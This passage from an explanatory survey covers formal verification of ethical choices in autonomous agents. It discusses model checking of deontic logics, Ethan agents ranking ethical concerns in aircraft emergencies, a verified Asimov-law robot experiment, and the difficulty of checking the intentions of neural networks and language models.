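In one test, the car is an ambulance, which should be allowed to leave the highway early in an emergency. The first version has this permission from the start. The second has a state in which the only optimal action is to cruise politely for at least one more step, so the ambulance is not permitted to leave as soon as it could. To permit this, the designers would have to give the emergency its own weight.

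The program checks whether a car has a duty, but not whether the car fulfils it, and this logic has no operator for belief. A separate tool, MCMAS, can check a logic like the one Lomuscio and Sergot developed for knowledge and faulty components, so a program could handle the conflict between the fall sensor and the camera.

Checking can be very fast when designers settle most of the ethical questions beforehand. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) models an unmanned aircraft that has to avoid between 3 and 40 obstacles before take-off. People had already labelled the actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and a program had removed the forbidden moves, so the checker only had to test conditions such as whether the aircraft could still take off. Six types of query took between 41 and 116 milliseconds each.

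### Three emergencies for an unmanned aircraft

Belief-based agent programs are easier to verify than DCEC because they choose between listed plans instead of searching for proofs. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, presents Ethan, a language for such agents. An Ethan agent has beliefs, goals and plans, and its ordinary plans follow the rules of the air. If none of them applies or all have failed, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, which are ranked by seriousness. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it compares their next worst violations.

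Dennis and colleagues worked out three emergencies with the help of a retired air force navigator and a private pilot.

| Emergency | Ranks of the concerns each plan violates | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Turn left: 1, 2. Turn right: 1, 3. Go straight on: 4 | Turn left |
| An aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has failed | Turn left: 2. Return to base: 4. Land at once: 2, 3, 4 | Turn left, then return to base when that fails |
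| Fuel is low | Field with power lines: 1, 2, 3, 4. Field with people: 2, 5. Empty road: 2, 4 | Land on the road |

In the first case, turning left damages the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and going straight risks hitting a manned aircraft. The agent considers only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or how bad the violation would be. It would therefore choose a plan that was certain to hit a person over one with a tiny risk of touching a manned aircraft.

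Dennis and colleagues then used a model checker on the second case to explore every order in which the plans might succeed or fail, while the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment. They verified four properties, one for each concern. Under each property, whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates that concern, it also believes that every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious. Each check took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

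These four properties are weaker than the rule they are meant to test. In the fuel case, an agent that landed among the power lines would satisfy the same kind of property, because the road also violates a concern of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this type can establish that the agent always picks the best plan.

### Right given its beliefs

The word "believes" in the formulas limits what these checks establish. The later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), describes the agent as choosing the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher makes the same point in a 2015 talk, where he says that verifying the agent covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

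For the care robot, a checker would supply every combination of incoming beliefs and test what the robot does with each. It could prove that the robot tries to call whenever it believes the resident has collapsed. A robot that calls about a dropped box would still satisfy this property, as would one that never believes anyone has collapsed because its microphone is broken. The method also becomes slower as the number of beliefs grows, since 20 independent yes-or-no beliefs give about a million combinations.

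The check also does not test whether the ranking of concerns is right. The printed code for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damaging the unmanned aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned one. Under Dennis and colleagues' definition, the agent would drive straight at the manned aircraft. The reversed order is surely a misprint, but a check of that kind would still pass, because the agent would be choosing the best plan under the policy it was given.

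Finding such mistakes requires testing specific cases. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes a smart home that would not evacuate people. It follows a version of double effect that forbids intending harm. People's safety is worth 10, but their leaving the house is worth −1, so leaving counts as a harm. The purpose of an evacuation is to make people leave, and if the home therefore counts as intending this, it is forbidden to evacuate them even from a fire. Dennis recommends checking overriding safety concerns and particular scenarios as well as whether the agent follows its theory. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue for similar reasons that asking the people affected for their values does not guarantee that a system is correct.

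### From the model to a robot

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put a verified decision module on a real robot. Two small humanoid robots moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena containing one "dangerous" object and one "safe" one. The first robot played a human unaware of the danger. The second followed Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting itself third. About once a second, the second robot simulated the results of its possible moves and chose the best. It could also propose its own moves, such as intercepting the "human", which matters in emergencies because a system that only vetoes bad actions cannot start a rescue.

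In one experiment, the robot's goal was the dangerous object, but nobody had ordered it to go there and the "human" was standing still. It went to the safe object instead. Other experiments tested whether the robot would put obeying orders before protecting itself, and saving the "human" before both. Bremner and colleagues also verified that the decision module obeys the three laws.

The conditions were much easier than those of a real emergency. Four cameras tracked everything in the arena 30 times a second, and the "human" moved at 2 centimetres a second, half the robot's speed. Bremner and colleagues report one trial of each experiment as representative of several. The proof applies to a translated model of the decision module. It treats the simulator's predictions as inputs, so it does not cover a wrong prediction about where the human is going.

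Other studies also examine the outcomes of an agent's decisions. Fisher, Jump and colleagues combined verification of an aircraft's agent with flight simulation, which can show how the aircraft responds to the agent's decisions. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a robot that tries to stop a human from falling into a hole. According to Dennis, they proved that the human does not fall if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, and they also calculated the probability of a fall.

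All these tests use small, constructed scenarios in a simulator or a laboratory. People wrote the rules, the ranks and the list of dangers by hand. The "planner" in the aircraft study was fixed code, written separately for each emergency, that returned three plans with their violations already marked. The tests are therefore good evidence that a program can apply a policy correctly and quickly, but little evidence that it can recognise an emergency nobody described to it.

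### When the beliefs are not written down

These methods also need a program whose beliefs and intentions other people can read. To check double effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explicitly require that the checker be able to find out, at any time, what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. They call this the "gray box" requirement because the checker doesn't need full access to the system's workings. Knowing what the system values is not enough to tell what it intends. Most people place a high value on winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably can't.

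A traditional planner meets half the requirement automatically because it has an explicit goal, but a system that only maximises a reward does not. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests giving such a system explicit goals and splitting its states into separate facts, so that good effects can be distinguished from bad ones.

These logics are harder to apply to large neural networks, which do not store "she has collapsed" or "I intend to call" as formulas. A designer can ask a language model what it intends, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that this relies on the system reporting its internal states honestly. The same problem applies to reasoning a model writes before it acts. Benchmarks do not solve this problem either. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how well language models reason about obligation and permission, but a model can draw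 the right conclusion about a duty without acting on it.

One workaround is to use the learned model only for perception and leave the decision to a program with explicit beliefs. A checker can then verify the program, but somebody still has to measure how often the learned model is wrong. If the model misses one collapse in twenty and the robot has no other evidence, the robot will fail to call for help just as often, even though its program has been verified. Perception was also the main weakness in the 2026 tests by Waldner and colleagues.

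Language models can also translate ordinary language into formulas for a separate reasoner. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of test problems about applying rules, includes a reference program in the logic language Prolog for every problem. It cites a 2026 finding that language models reason better about statutes when paired with a Prolog solver. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a language model drafts facts and rules from plain English, and a symbolic engine works out which arguments succeed. When the model answers a question about a case, the software checks every citation and quotation against the source documents. If the answer fails the check, the model tries once more, and if the second answer also fails, the user sees a notice instead.

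This check catches invented quotations but not mistranslated rules. If the resident says "don't call anyone unless I fall" and the model leaves out the exception, the reasoner will apply the wrong rule without raising an error. The resident or a carer could catch this by reading the rule in plain English before the robot uses it.

A third approach builds a written rule into the learned model. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) trains a network to estimate which moves a vehicle is permitted to make, using demonstrations in which vehicles either stay or advance. The program then multiplies each estimate by a factor that is zero if the move leads to a conflict with another vehicle, so the network cannot learn to permit such a move. Training also penalises situations in which nothing is permitted, which corresponds to axiom D. But if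 staying and advancing both lead to a conflict, both estimates become zero and training cannot change that. The vehicle then has no permitted move, and the estimates do not show which conflict is less bad, which is the information most needed in such an emergency.
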